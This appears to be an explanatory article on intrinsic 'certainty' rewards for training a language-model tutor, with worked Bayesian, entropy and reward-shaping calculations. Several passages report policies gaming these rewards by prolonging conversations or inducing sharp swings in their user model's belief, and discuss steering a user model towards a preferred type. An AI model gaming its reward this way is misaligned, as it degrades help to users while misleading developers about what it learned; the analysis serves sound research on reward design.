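# Rewarding an AI agent for reducing its uncertainty about a user without knowing the user's true preference

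## What it means to pay an agent for certainty about a user

Suppose a company trains a language model to work as a tutor. A new student arrives, and the tutor does not know whether this student learns better from stories or from hands-on activities. After the lesson, a judge scores the whole conversation, and that score is the only feedback the tutor gets. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards whatever earned more of it. One way to help the training along is to add a small reward after each exchange if the tutor has become more certain about what kind of student it is talking to. This reward can be computed without knowing what the student really prefers, because it depends only on the tutor's estimate. For the same reason, a tutor that becomes certain of the wrong preference earns the same reward as one that becomes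 equally certain of the right one.

The tutor comes from real experiments. Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues built Education Dialogue, where a teacher model guides a student through a random topic, in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024). Wan, Wu and colleagues later used it in *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (2025) to compare several rewards for learning about the student, who prefers either storytelling or hands-on activities.

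### Why pay at every turn, and why without a label

One good reason to judge a lesson only as a whole is that the value of a single turn often depends on what comes later, as Shani and colleagues point out. A chatbot should usually answer a question directly, but if it lacks the facts, it might do better to ask for details first. A rater who sees only that turn cannot tell which case it is, so the researchers collect feedback on complete conversations.

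The reward is sparse because a ten-turn lesson yields only one score, and the learning algorithm has to work out which turns earned it. If the tutor asks early on how the student likes to learn, hears "stories", and then explains the topic badly, the score is low and training discourages the question along with the explanation. Wan and colleagues point out that when most users in the training data are of one kind, a model can score fairly well by treating everyone as part of that majority, so training does little to encourage exploration.

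*What Does The User Want?* (Geishauser, Hu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from a system that helps people find restaurants. One component asks questions, and another supplies answers and ends the conversation. The standard reward is −1 per turn, plus 20 at the end for success or 0 for failure. In the example, the asking component asks about the price range, gets the answer "something cheap", and confirms it. The user then wants the address, but the other component says goodbye, so the dialogue fails. The asking component receives −1 for each of its two correct moves and 0 at the end. A reward based on the change in the system's estimate of the price range instead gives 1.0 for the question and 0.22 for the confirmation, whatever the other component does afterwards.

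A per-turn reward could also reward the tutor whenever its estimate moves closer to the student's real preference. This requires knowing the real preference, which is easy with simulated students because each one is assigned a learning style. For real users, the true preference is rarely known. Wan and colleagues suggest that deployed products train a classifier on users' behaviour and final choices, such as clicks, but these provide only late and indirect labels.

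Rewarding an agent for certainty largely removes the need to know the user's true preference. It still requires a way to estimate, from a conversation, which preference the user holds out of a list that someone wrote in advance. The reward can be no better than that estimate.

### The hidden type and the belief about it

The *user type*, $u$, is the hidden fact about the user, and $u^*$ is its true value. Wan and colleagues assume that the type stays fixed for the whole conversation. This makes the tutor's task a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), in which an agent acts, receives observations, and collects rewards that depend on a state it cannot fully see. The visible part of the state is the conversation so far, and the hidden part is the user type. An action is the tutor's next message, and an observation is the student's reply. The type affects both how the student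 replies and how much a given lesson helps.

Since the agent cannot see $u$, it works with a *belief* $b_t$, a probability distribution over the possible types given the conversation up to turn $t$. Bayes' rule fixes how an ideal belief moves when a reply comes in:

$$b_{t+1}(u) \propto P(\text{reply} \mid \text{conversation}, u)\; b_t(u)$$

The update multiplies the old probability of each type by how likely that type was to give this reply, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the tutor starts with a probability of 0.5 each for "storytelling" and "hands-on". It asks what the student would like to do next, and the student wants to hear who discovered the effect. If storytelling students give this reply 45% of the time and hands-on students 5% of the time, the probability of "storytelling" becomes 0.225 / (0.225 + 0.025) = 0.9. The two percentages affect this result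 only through their ratio, nine to one.

Nobody has a table of such likelihoods for open-ended conversation, so a *user model* replaces the calculation. It reads the conversation and outputs the belief directly. In the tutoring experiment, the user model is a separate language model prompted to predict the student's learning style. The student is a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user during training or testing. Simulated users are needed because reinforcement learning requires far more conversations than live people could practically supply.

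The judge's score for the lesson is the *extrinsic reward*, the reward for the task itself. A payment for changes in the belief is an *intrinsic reward*, which comes from the agent's side of the conversation and not from success at the task. Wan and colleagues add the two together at each turn:

$$r_t = \alpha_{\text{ext}} R^{\text{ext}}_t + \alpha_{\text{int}} R^{\text{int}}_t - \text{penalty}$$

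The extrinsic term is zero until the last turn, and the penalty discourages the model from drifting far from its starting point. The designer chooses the weights. For the tutor, they were 1 on the lesson's score and 9 on the intrinsic reward.

### Entropy, divergence and the reward formulas

*Entropy* is a single number for how spread out a belief is:

$$H(b) = -\sum_u b(u) \ln b(u)$$

Entropy is zero when one type has probability 1 and largest when all types are equally likely. The maximum is $\ln n$ for $n$ types, so it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ for two. These values are in nats because they use the natural logarithm. One nat is about 1.44 bits, the unit for logarithms to base 2.

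Entropy looks at one belief at a time. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, compares two:

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\Vert\, q) = \sum_u p(u) \ln \frac{p(u)}{q(u)}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise, and swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the result.

The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less (0.95 in the tutoring experiment).

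| Reward | Per-turn form | Difference between turns | Needs $u^*$? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $\ln n - H(b_{t+1})$ | $H(b_t) - \gamma H(b_{t+1})$ | no |
| Accuracy | $b_{t+1}(u^*) - 1/n$ | $\gamma\, b_{t+1}(u^*) - b_t(u^*)$ | yes |
| Log-accuracy | $\ln n + \ln b_{t+1}(u^*)$ | $\gamma \ln b_{t+1}(u^*) - \ln b_t(u^*)$ | yes |
| Information gain | $D_{\text{KL}}(b_{t+1} \Vert b_t)$ | none | no |

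Wan and colleagues test all of these except the per-turn log-accuracy reward, which is in the table only to complete the pattern. A reward is *grounded* if it uses the user's true type. The entropy and information-gain rewards aren't grounded, because they use only quantities that the user model produces.

The two middle columns differ in how they reward long conversations. Suppose the belief reaches 0.9/0.1 in the first of ten turns and stays there. The per-turn entropy reward gives 0.37 nats every turn, or 3.7 in total, so a longer conversation gets more reward even if the agent learns nothing new. Leaving the discount aside, the difference form gives a reward only in the first turn. Over any conversation, the intermediate entropies cancel and its total is the starting entropy minus the final entropy. Adding the discounted change in some function of the state or belief is called *potential-based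 shaping*, and all three difference forms in the table are examples of it. Information gain also compares two successive beliefs, but it is not potential-based shaping because it is not the change in any single function of them, and its rewards do not cancel in the same way.

### One step of belief under four rewards

When the tutor's belief moves from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1, its entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.33 nats. With $\gamma = 1$ for simplicity, the entropy reward is the difference, 0.37. The reward is the same whether the student prefers stories or would much rather build something.

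The log-accuracy reward depends on whether the favoured type is the true one. If it is, the true type's probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 and the reward is $\ln(0.9/0.5) = +0.59$. If not, the true type's probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.1 and the reward is $\ln(0.1/0.5) = -1.61$. The penalty for being wrong is nearly three times the reward for being right. If the favoured type is true nine times in ten, the average reward is 0.37, which equals the reduction in entropy. The plain accuracy reward is symmetric, at +0.4 or −0.4.

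If the belief moves further, to 0.99/0.01, the gap widens. The entropy reward rises to 0.64 whether the belief is right or wrong, while the log-accuracy reward is 0.68 if it is right and −3.91 if it is wrong. An agent on the entropy reward therefore always gains by making its user model more extreme, but an agent on log-accuracy also risks a steeply growing penalty for being wrong.

When a belief moves from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1, information gain and the entropy reward are both 0.37. They differ when the agent already leans one way. If the belief swings from 0.9/0.1 to 0.1/0.9, the entropy reward is zero because the entropy hasn't changed, but information gain is 1.76. If the belief falls back from 0.9/0.1 to 0.5/0.5, the entropy reward is -0.37 and information gain is 0.51. Rewarding an agent for discovering its mistake has some merit, and the entropy reward fails to do this, but information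 gain gives the same 1.76 when the belief swings away from the truth.

### Where the idea comes from

Researchers were scoring inquiries by how far they narrow a belief long before language models existed. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, built on Claude Shannon's work on information to compare experiments for a scientist who wants to learn about the world and has no particular decision to make. The best experiment is then the one with the largest fall in entropy, averaged over the results the experimenter expects. This average is called *expected information gain*, and Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023), in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design*, note that it equals the expected KL divergence between the new belief and the old one. So although the entropy and information-gain rewards can differ sharply for a single answer, their averages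 before the answer arrives are equal, provided the belief follows Bayes' rule and the average uses the experimenter's own predictions.

Lindley did not derive his measure from decision theory, but Bernardo justified it that way in 1979, according to the review *Optimal experimental design* (2024). The justification uses the logarithmic score, which rewards an experimenter with the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Under this score, the value of an experiment is exactly its expected information gain, a result that *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) restates.

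Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues brought the measure into planning in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010). The reward in an ordinary POMDP depends on the true state and the action, so it cannot depend on what the agent knows. They let the reward depend on the agent's belief, and their leading example is the per-turn entropy reward from the table above, in bits. They also proved that existing planning algorithms work with limited changes as long as the reward is a convex function of the belief, as negative entropy is. Thomas, Hutin and Buffet dropped that condition in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021). In one of their examples, an agent monitoring a museum earns a reward whenever it assigns more than a set probability to any single location for a visitor, whether or not the visitor is there.

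Araya-López and colleagues consider the objection that information is only a means to an end, so a well-defined problem should reward only the end. For example, a designer can reward a diagnostic system for a correct final guess instead of for its confidence. They reply that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use, as in surveillance, where nobody knows beforehand what will turn up or what to do about it. That defence fits the tutor badly, because its developers know the information is for improving the lesson, and they add the intrinsic reward because it might make a good policy easier to learn.

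This use of the reward, as an aid to training, follows curiosity research. In *VIME*, Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016) trained agents on simulated control tasks in which reward is extremely rare. A car in a valley, for instance, gets +1 only once it has escaped. Agents that explored at random almost never reached the goal. The researchers added to the external reward the KL divergence between the agent's new and old beliefs about how its environment behaves, so the agent was rewarded for actions whose results taught it something, long before it reached the goal.

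Wan and colleagues apply this to conversation, noting that in dialogue the user is the world the agent explores. They describe their work as the first to use such rewards in training large language models. Dialogue research had the idea earlier, as the 2021 restaurant system shows. That system's belief about the price range starts with all the probability on "none". After the user says "something cheap", the probabilities are 0.5 for cheap, 0.3 for moderate and 0.2 for expensive. Entropy has risen from 0 to 1.03 nats, so a reward equal to the fall in entropy would have penalized a good question. Geishauser and colleagues avoid this by rewarding the distance between the beliefs before and after the answer, measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a symmetric relative of KL).

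Lindley's experimenter updates beliefs by Bayes' rule, and the agents in *VIME* use an approximation to it. In the tutoring experiment, a prompted language model instead reads the conversation and outputs the belief, and nothing in the set-up ensures that its outputs follow Bayes' rule.

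## Theory: when the entropy reward is sound

If the user model followed Bayes' rule with the right likelihoods, the entropy reward would on average equal the log-accuracy reward, without requiring any student's true preference. A second argument for the entropy reward, from the theory of reward shaping, works even when the user model is wrong. But it requires the rewards to cancel over the whole conversation, and they don't quite cancel in a conversation that ends.

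### Why certainty can stand in for accuracy

A belief is *calibrated* if its probabilities match how often the types turn out to be true. For example, if the user model is calibrated, then across all the moments with many students when it outputs 0.9 for storytelling, the student prefers stories 90% of the time.

For a calibrated belief $b$, the true type is $u$ with probability $b(u)$, and the log-accuracy is then $\ln b(u)$. The average is therefore

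$$\mathbb{E}[\ln b(u^*)] = \sum_u b(u) \ln b(u) = -H(b)$$

which is minus the entropy. Applying this to the beliefs before and after a reply gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma \ln b_{t+1}(u^*) - \ln b_t(u^*)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[H(b_t) - \gamma H(b_{t+1})\big]$$

with the log-accuracy reward on the left and the entropy reward on the right. This is why both rewards averaged 0.37 for the step from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1. The match is special to the logarithm. For plain accuracy, the average of $b(u^*)$ is the sum of the squared probabilities (0.82 for a 0.9/0.1 belief), so the entropy reward doesn't stand in for that one.

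If the equation holds for every policy, the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Calibration at the start of training is not enough, because training changes the conversations. An exact Bayesian belief satisfies the equation for every policy if its prior and likelihoods are correct. This is because the tutor chooses each message based only on the conversation so far, so its choice adds no new information about the student.

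The entropy reward is also less noisy than the log-accuracy reward. For the same step, the log-accuracy reward is +0.59 with some students and −1.61 with others, with an average of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.66, while the entropy reward is always 0.37. Noisy rewards slow reinforcement learning, so a developer with a calibrated user model would have some reason to prefer the entropy reward even if they knew every student's true preference.

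A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated but nearly useless, so statisticians usually try to make forecasts as sharp as possible *subject to calibration*. Entropy measures sharpness. Rewarding sharpness alone is fine as long as something else keeps the forecasts calibrated, as Bayes' rule with the right likelihoods would.

### What exact updating rules out

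Before the student replies, the tutor can calculate how each possible reply would change its belief. In the earlier example, storytelling students ask who discovered the effect 45% of the time and hands-on students 5% of the time. If the tutor initially considers the two types equally likely, that reply has probability 0.25 and raises the probability of "storytelling" to 0.9. Any other reply has probability 0.75 and lowers it to about 0.367. The average is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.367 = 0.5, exactly the starting probability.

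This always happens. Bayes' rule divides by the probability of the reply, and averaging over replies multiplies by it again:

$$\sum_{\text{reply}} P(\text{reply})\, b_{t+1}(u) = \sum_{\text{reply}} P(\text{reply} \mid u)\, b_t(u) = b_t(u)$$

A *martingale* is a quantity whose expected next value equals its present value. An exact belief is a martingale, which limits what a tutor can do to its own user model. Whatever message the tutor sends, the average probability of "storytelling" after the reply is the same as before. The message affects only how far apart the possible new probabilities are. A tutor that finds storytelling students easier to teach therefore can't use leading questions to push an exact belief towards "storytelling", because the likelihoods already account for how hands-on students answer such questions. Controlling behaviour, in which an agent steers the user or the user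 model towards one type instead of finding out the true one, requires either an error in the updating or a preference that can change.

The martingale property also explains why expected entropy never rises. Entropy is concave, so if a belief can move in either direction but stays the same on average, its expected entropy falls. In the example, it falls from 0.69 nats before the reply to 0.57 after it. The expected fall is zero only if each reply is equally likely from every type, so the agent earns nothing on average for a pointless question. Leaving the discount aside, no question has a negative expected value.

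A theorem by Barenboim and Indelman (2022), in *Adaptive Information Belief Space Planning*, also limits how far entropy can fall on average. They saved computing time for robots that plan under uncertainty by treating $K$ different observations as one. They proved that this merging never lowers the expected entropy and raises it by at most $\ln K$. If a planner merges all the possible replies to a question, the reply carries no information and the belief doesn't change. So a question with $K$ possible replies reduces entropy on average by between 0 and $\ln K$, which is at most 0.69 nats for a yes-or-no question.

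These results hold on average, but a single answer can raise entropy. Suppose the tutor already believes the student prefers storytelling with probability 0.9 and hands-on learning with probability 0.1, and asks a question that 90% of storytelling students and 10% of hands-on students answer with "yes". The student says yes with probability 0.82, which lowers entropy by 0.26 nats, and no with probability 0.18, which returns the belief to 0.5/0.5 and raises entropy by 0.37 nats. On average, entropy falls by 0.15 nats. The tutor loses reward on the "no" even though the question was good and the answer useful, so training needs many conversations before the average shows.

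### When the belief settles on the truth

Falling entropy is compatible with a belief that stalls halfway. Whether it reaches the truth depends on the odds between the true type $u^*$ and each rival $u$, which Bayes' rule updates by addition once they are in logarithms:

$$\ln \frac{b_T(u^*)}{b_T(u)} = \ln \frac{b_0(u^*)}{b_0(u)} + \sum_{t} \ln \frac{P(\text{reply}_t \mid u^*)}{P(\text{reply}_t \mid u)}$$

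The first term on the right is the prior. If the prior gives the true type a probability of zero, that term is minus infinity and no amount of conversation can change it. This happens when a student learns best by arguing but the list contains only stories and activities. The terms in the sum are the evidence. If the likelihoods are right, each term averages to the KL divergence between the replies of the two types, which is never negative. The divergence is zero when the two types reply alike, so the tutor also has to keep asking questions that they would answer differently. If the divergence stays above some positive minimum, the sum grows without limit and the probability of the true type goes to 1. If the likelihoods are wrong, the terms can average below zero, and the tutor can become just as certain of a false type.

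For a storytelling student, each question like the example adds 0.69 to the log-odds on average, and ten of them bring the odds to roughly 970 to 1. For a hands-on student, each adds 0.41 and the odds after ten are about 60 to 1, because a hands-on student mostly reveals the preference by not asking about the discoverer. These figures assume ten different questions whose answers are independent once the type is known, since repeating the same question would mostly yield the same answer.

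*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) proves a more general convergence result for an agent whose only goal is to learn. This Bayesian agent, called KL-KSA, acts to gather as much information as possible about which environment it is in. It learns the true environment, meaning that it learns to predict the consequences even of actions it does not take. Ordinary Bayesian learning does not guarantee this, because an agent may never find out what those actions would have led to.

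KL-KSA works with any countable list of candidate environments, but the main case studied is the list of all computable stochastic environments. A list that broad is unlikely to leave out the true environment, whereas a tutor that considers only two learning styles may leave out the student's actual style. KL-KSA also doesn't have to teach, so it never has to decide when it has asked enough questions.

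An earlier design shows how easily a reward for learning can go wrong. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Orseau explains that his first knowledge-seeking agent worked only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it could mistake noise for information and might "stare at a detuned TV screen forever". *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) calls this design entropy-seeking. The agent seeks *high* entropy in its observations, whereas the entropy reward favors *low* entropy over user types. An entropy-seeking tutor might ask each student to name a random number. The reply would be hard to predict but would contain no information about learning styles, so an exact belief would not change, and the question would earn nothing under either KL-KSA's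 objective or the entropy reward.

For an agent that learns forever, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also requires either that the agent discount future information or that its prior have finite entropy. A prior over a finite list of $n$ types always meets this requirement, since its entropy is at most $\ln n$. The expected information gain, summed over any number of turns, can't exceed the starting entropy, because the agent can only remove uncertainty about the student that it had at the start. With two types, the total is at most 0.69 nats for the whole conversation.

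Even an agent with correct beliefs can fail to ask the right questions if it looks only one step ahead. Thomas and colleagues tested this with an agent that doesn't know where it is on a grid of black and white cells. It can either look at the colour of its cell or move to the next one. Moving reveals nothing by itself, so a one-step planner assigns it no value. On a layout with a large striped region, they measured a discounted fall in entropy of 1.99 for the one-step planner and 2.96 for their tree search. A tutor faces a similar problem when a student needs some small talk before saying anything useful. Reinforcement learning can in principle credit the small talk for the information that follows, provided the agent learns the connection during training.

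### Why the difference form leaves the best policy alone

Unlike the arguments so far, the theory of reward shaping does not need an accurate user model. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that a designer can add $\gamma \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ without changing which policy is best, where the potential $\Phi$ is any function of the state. They also showed that any other form of addition may make a worse policy look optimal, unless the designer knows more about the problem. Eck, Soh and colleagues, in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping for POMDPs*, extended the method to planning under partial observability by defining the potential over the agent's beliefs, and Wan and colleagues rely on the theorem in that paper.

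With $\Phi(b) = -H(b)$, the added reward is the entropy reward in its difference form. The intermediate entropies cancel even with the discount included:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \big[H(b_t) - \gamma H(b_{t+1})\big] = H(b_0) - \gamma^T H(b_T)$$

Entropy never exceeds $\ln n$ and $\gamma^T$ shrinks towards zero, so over an unlimited horizon only $H(b_0)$ remains. This is the entropy before the tutor has done anything, so it is the same for every policy and can't change which one is best.

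The cancellation depends on using the same discount factor throughout. If a developer trains with $\gamma = 0.95$ but rewards the tutor with the plain difference $H(b_t) - H(b_{t+1})$, the sum retains a penalty on every turn equal to 5% of the remaining entropy. This gives the tutor an incentive to become certain early that is unrelated to the lesson.

The derivation doesn't use Bayes' rule or calibration, so the terms would still cancel if $H(b_t)$ came from a terrible user model or were replaced by an unrelated number, such as a count of the vowels in the conversation. The cancellation also means that shaping can't improve the best policy. It can only help training find that policy, which is the benefit Wan and colleagues hope for.

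The model that scores the tutor's lessons doesn't account for the student's preferred style, and Wan and colleagues remark that optimizing its score hurts personalization. They still expect the intrinsic reward to make the tutor adapt to its students. But if shaping left the best policy unchanged, a fully trained tutor would have no reason to adapt. Any adaptation would have to come from training that stops short of the best policy, or from an intrinsic reward that doesn't fully cancel.

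### What remains when the conversation ends

When a lesson ends, the term $\gamma^T H(b_T)$ remains. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, derives this leftover term for any potential and gives an example where it changes which state the agent prefers. The agent can finish in one of two states. One gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10, and the other gives no reward but has a potential of 1,000. With shaping, the agent compares $100 + 10\gamma$ with $1000\gamma$, so it prefers the state with no reward for any discount factor above about 0.1.

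In a ten-turn lesson with the tutoring experiment's settings, the leftover term is zero for a tutor that ends fully certain of one type, while a tutor that ends at 0.5/0.5 loses 9 × 0.95¹⁰ × 0.69 ≈ 3.7 units of reward. The difference is 5.9 when counted at the last turn instead of from the start of the lesson, so ending certain is worth as much as 5.9 extra points from the judge. These figures are calculated from the settings, not measured, and their importance depends on how widely the judge's scores range. They also assume that training applies the difference formula on the last turn too.

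The tutor gets those points for being certain of *either* type. Under the log-accuracy reward, the leftover is $\gamma^T \ln b_T(u^*)$, which favours ending certain of the true type. If the belief is calibrated, the two leftovers are equal on average, by the identity above. So even with the shaping argument, calibration still matters through this one term.

Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. For the entropy reward, zero potential corresponds to complete certainty, so the last turn adds a reward equal to whatever entropy is left, and every conversation's rewards add up to $H(b_0)$. A tutor that has learned nothing therefore receives the same total as one that reduced its uncertainty along the way, but only at the end. The guarantee requires these equal totals, because shaping may change when the reward arrives but not how much there is. Grześ had earlier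 suggested giving no shaping reward on the last turn, but this doesn't help, because the same difference then reappears one turn earlier.

Someone who plans instead of training may want to keep the leftover potential of the last belief. Eck and colleagues wanted to improve the choices of planners that look only a few steps ahead. For such a planner, this potential stands in for everything beyond the horizon, and it is useful because it changes the plan. Grześ notes that Eck and colleagues' finite-horizon theorem guarantees an unchanged policy only as the horizon approaches infinity. Canonaco, Ardon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, describe the same bias in reinforcement learning generally, where limits on computation usually force a finite horizon.

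In *BAMDP Shaping*, Lidayan, Dennis and Russell (2024) study the Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process (BAMDP), in which an agent doesn't know at first which environment it is in and the state includes everything it has observed so far. They prove that an added reward is guaranteed to preserve the best way of learning and acting if and only if it is a potential difference over these histories. When $\gamma = 1$, the reduction in the entropy of the agent's belief is one such reward. Tutoring fits the BAMDP well, with the hidden type as the unknown environment and the conversation as the history.

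They think a potential that measures information should not be cancelled at the end of each episode, because what the agent has learned is still useful afterwards. This holds for a robot that returns to the same maze, but not for a tutor that meets a new student each time and starts again from the prior. An assistant that remembers a user and meets them again the next week is closer to the robot, so its designer would do better to treat the whole series of conversations as one episode.

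Lidayan and colleagues have another theorem for ordinary training, which doesn't require the extra rewards to cancel at the end of each episode. If the potential has an upper limit and never falls at any point in training, the extra rewards eventually become too small to matter. The number of levers an agent has ever tried meets these conditions, but a user model's certainty does not, because it falls after a surprising answer and whenever a new student arrives.

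### How agents exploit rewards that do not cancel

The per-turn entropy reward has no such cancellation. At the tutor's weight of 9, each extra turn at full certainty would add 9 × 0.69 = 6.2 units. Delaying the judge's score by a turn reduces it by only 5%, so the tutor gains by keeping the student talking unless the score is above about 120. Wan and colleagues report that policies trained on the per-turn entropy and per-turn accuracy rewards did learn to prolong conversations, which reduced quality. The accuracy reward uses the student's true type, but this doesn't prevent the exploit, because a tutor that has identified the type correctly can earn the reward again on every extra turn.

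Lidayan and colleagues saw much the same behaviour in a simulated car that has to rock its way out of a valley. The car loses a point for each step until it reaches the goal. When they also rewarded it at every step for its distance from the bottom, it got further uphill early in training but then learned to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have stopped the extra reward. Turning the distance into a potential difference removed the exploit, but the car then learned no faster than with no extra reward. It learned faster only when they used the greatest distance reached so far during training, smoothed over time, as the potential. Putting the entropy reward in the right form would likewise make it harmless, but experiments are needed to show whether it also helps.

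Information gain has a different weakness, because it rewards belief changes in both directions. If the tutor's belief goes from 0.5/0.5 to 0.9/0.1 and back, the tutor knows no more than at the start but has received 0.37 + 0.51 = 0.88 nats of reward. Five such round trips take ten turns and yield 4.4 nats, while the entropy reward over those turns would be zero apart from the effect of the discount.

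An exact Bayesian belief may occasionally swing like this, when a student gives a misleading answer and then corrects it. It can't do so on average, because the expected total information gain is at most 0.69 nats for two types. Developers can use this limit to check the user model without labels. If the undiscounted information gain averages more than 0.69 nats per conversation over many conversations, the model is not updating correctly for those students, and the policy may be getting reward from the errors. Wan and colleagues found that their policy maximized information gain by causing sharp shifts in the predicted type from one turn to the next, and they considered this more serious than what they saw with the entropy rewards.

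### How much a nat of certainty is worth

If the reward for certainty doesn't cancel, it needs a weight relative to the task reward, which developers usually tune by hand. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, argue that this weight should be 1. They start from active inference, a theory that treats both perception and action as approximate Bayesian inference. Under this theory, an agent chooses the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, which is the plan's expected loss minus its expected information gain. Both terms come from the same formula and are measured in nats, so there is no separate weight to tune.

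The proof covers only finite-horizon, undiscounted problems in which the hidden state stays fixed, each observation carries a known penalty, and the episode ends when the agent commits to an answer. An extension covers problems where the agent also moves around and earns rewards along the way, as long as gathering information doesn't change the hidden state. With discounting, the equivalence still holds, but information counts for more relative to later reward, so the agent explores a little more in its early steps.

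Expected information gains add up to the total expected fall in entropy. An agent that gives information gain a weight of 1 therefore maximizes its task reward minus one unit for each nat of uncertainty left when it commits. Grześ's correction removes this final penalty, but Cooper and Velasquez keep it so that a short-sighted planner will gather more information than its own horizon would justify. This often helped in their tests. In a navigation task on an 8×8 grid, their planner succeeded 66.5% of the time, compared with 2.5% for a planner with the same horizon and no reward for information.

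The extra curiosity is wasteful when the information can't change the decision. The tutor whose belief is 0.9/0.1 is an example. It can ask the question that 90% of storytelling students and 10% of hands-on students answer with "yes", and it has to choose a style after at most one more question. If a lesson in the right style is worth 1 point and a lesson in the wrong style −1, teaching with stories straight away is worth 0.8 on average. After a "yes", the tutor still teaches with stories. After a "no", its belief is 0.5/0.5 and either style is worth 0 on average. The average over both answers is again 0.8, so the question has no value for the decision. But its expected information gain is 0.15 nats, so an agent with a weight of 1 will ask it whenever the penalty for asking is less than 0.15 points.

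Cooper and Velasquez find such over-exploration in the one test environment where the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the reward for a right one. In the five environments for which they list a best weight, the weight that produced the most reward was 1 in two and 0.5 in three. The derivation also treats the task rewards as if they were already in nats, a gap that more tests wouldn't close. Multiplying all the rewards by ten changes neither the task nor its best policy, but it makes a nat of information count for a tenth as much relative to those rewards. A weight of 1 is therefore only as well justified as the choice of units for the task reward. A judge's score for a lesson has no natural units, so the derivation gives no basis for calling the tutor's weight of 9 too high or too low.

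## Theory: how certainty can settle on the wrong value

An exact belief settles on a student's true type if the user model correctly predicts the student's answers, the true type is on its list, the tutor keeps asking questions that separate the types, and the student's preference stays the same. The formula for the entropy reward includes none of these conditions, so a tutor can collect the whole reward when one of them fails.

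### When the user model expects the wrong answers

Suppose the user model assumes, as before, that 45% of storytelling students and 5% of hands-on students ask who discovered an effect. One hands-on student likes biographies and asks 25% of the time. The belief drifts towards "storytelling", even though 25% is exactly halfway between the two assumed rates. Each time the student asks, the log-odds move towards "storytelling" by ln(0.45/0.05) = 2.20, and each time the student doesn't ask, they move back by only ln(0.95/0.55) = 0.55. The average movement is 0.25 × 2.20 − 0.75 × 0.55 = 0.14 per question, in the wrong direction. After twenty questions, the odds are typically about 16 to 1 for storytelling.

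In general, if the student's replies really follow a distribution $q$, the average movement of the log-odds between two types $u$ and $v$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid u)}{P(\text{reply} \mid v)}\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, P_v) - D_{\text{KL}}(q \,\Vert\, P_u)$$

where $P_u$ and $P_v$ are the replies that the user model expects from each type. The belief drifts towards the type with the smaller divergence from the student's real replies. For the student who likes biographies, the divergence is 0.09 for storytelling and 0.23 for hands-on.

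*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) shows, without assuming that the model is correct, that under certain conditions Bayesian beliefs end up within a set of values that depends on the model, on which values the prior allows, and on how the data arise. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) shows for a very broad class of models that the belief concentrates near the allowed values with the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution. *Consistency a Posteriori* (Berk, 1970) gives conditions under which a belief converges to a single value, and so to full certainty, whether or not the model is correct. So the tutor eventually earns the full 0.69 nats from the student who likes biographies, the same as from a student whose type it gets right.

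Berk's 1966 set can also contain several values, and then the belief may never settle. This would happen with a student who asks about the discoverer roughly 20% of the time, because both types then fit the replies equally well in the long run. Even so, after ten questions, one type has a probability above 0.93 in about 70% of conversations.

The developer could correct the reply rates by estimating them from students whose type is known. With 100 labelled students of each type, the standard error on a rate of 5% is about 2 percentage points. But even perfect averages would not correct the belief about the student who likes biographies. Suppose hands-on students ask 5% of the time on average, but some ask more often than others. The user model is then calibrated after one question but overconfident after many, because it treats repeated evidence of one student's habits as independent evidence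 of a type. To correct this, the developer needs several answers from each labelled student.

### Choosing questions with the wrong model

A model of the user is *misspecified* if none of its settings match how real users behave. An agent can rely on this model both to interpret the user's answers and to choose which questions to ask.

*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) tested this on simulated people choosing whether to accept a gamble. There were 200 gambles, each with one possible gain and one possible loss. The learner assumed that people follow expected utility theory, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. One version of the learner asked 100 questions at random, and the other chose 100 questions for their expected information gain. When the assumption was right,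 both reached about the same accuracy, but the version that chose its questions got there faster. The researchers then simulated people using cumulative prospect theory, which describes real choices better, with settings that expected utility theory couldn't reproduce. For these people, the version that chose its questions predicted answers to the full set of gambles worse than the one that asked at random.

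One reason is that informative questions may differ from the situations in which the learner later uses its belief. If the truth is a curve and the model can only fit straight lines, a line fitted to points from one end of the curve is badly wrong at the other end. *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) splits the resulting error into three parts: how far the best available model is from the truth, how far the fitted model is from that best one, and a cross term that raises the error when those two gaps are in the same direction. Expected information gain accounts for neither the cross term nor whether the questions are representative. Adding both to the criterion improved results in the paper's experiments, but requires knowing which situations the model will be used in later.

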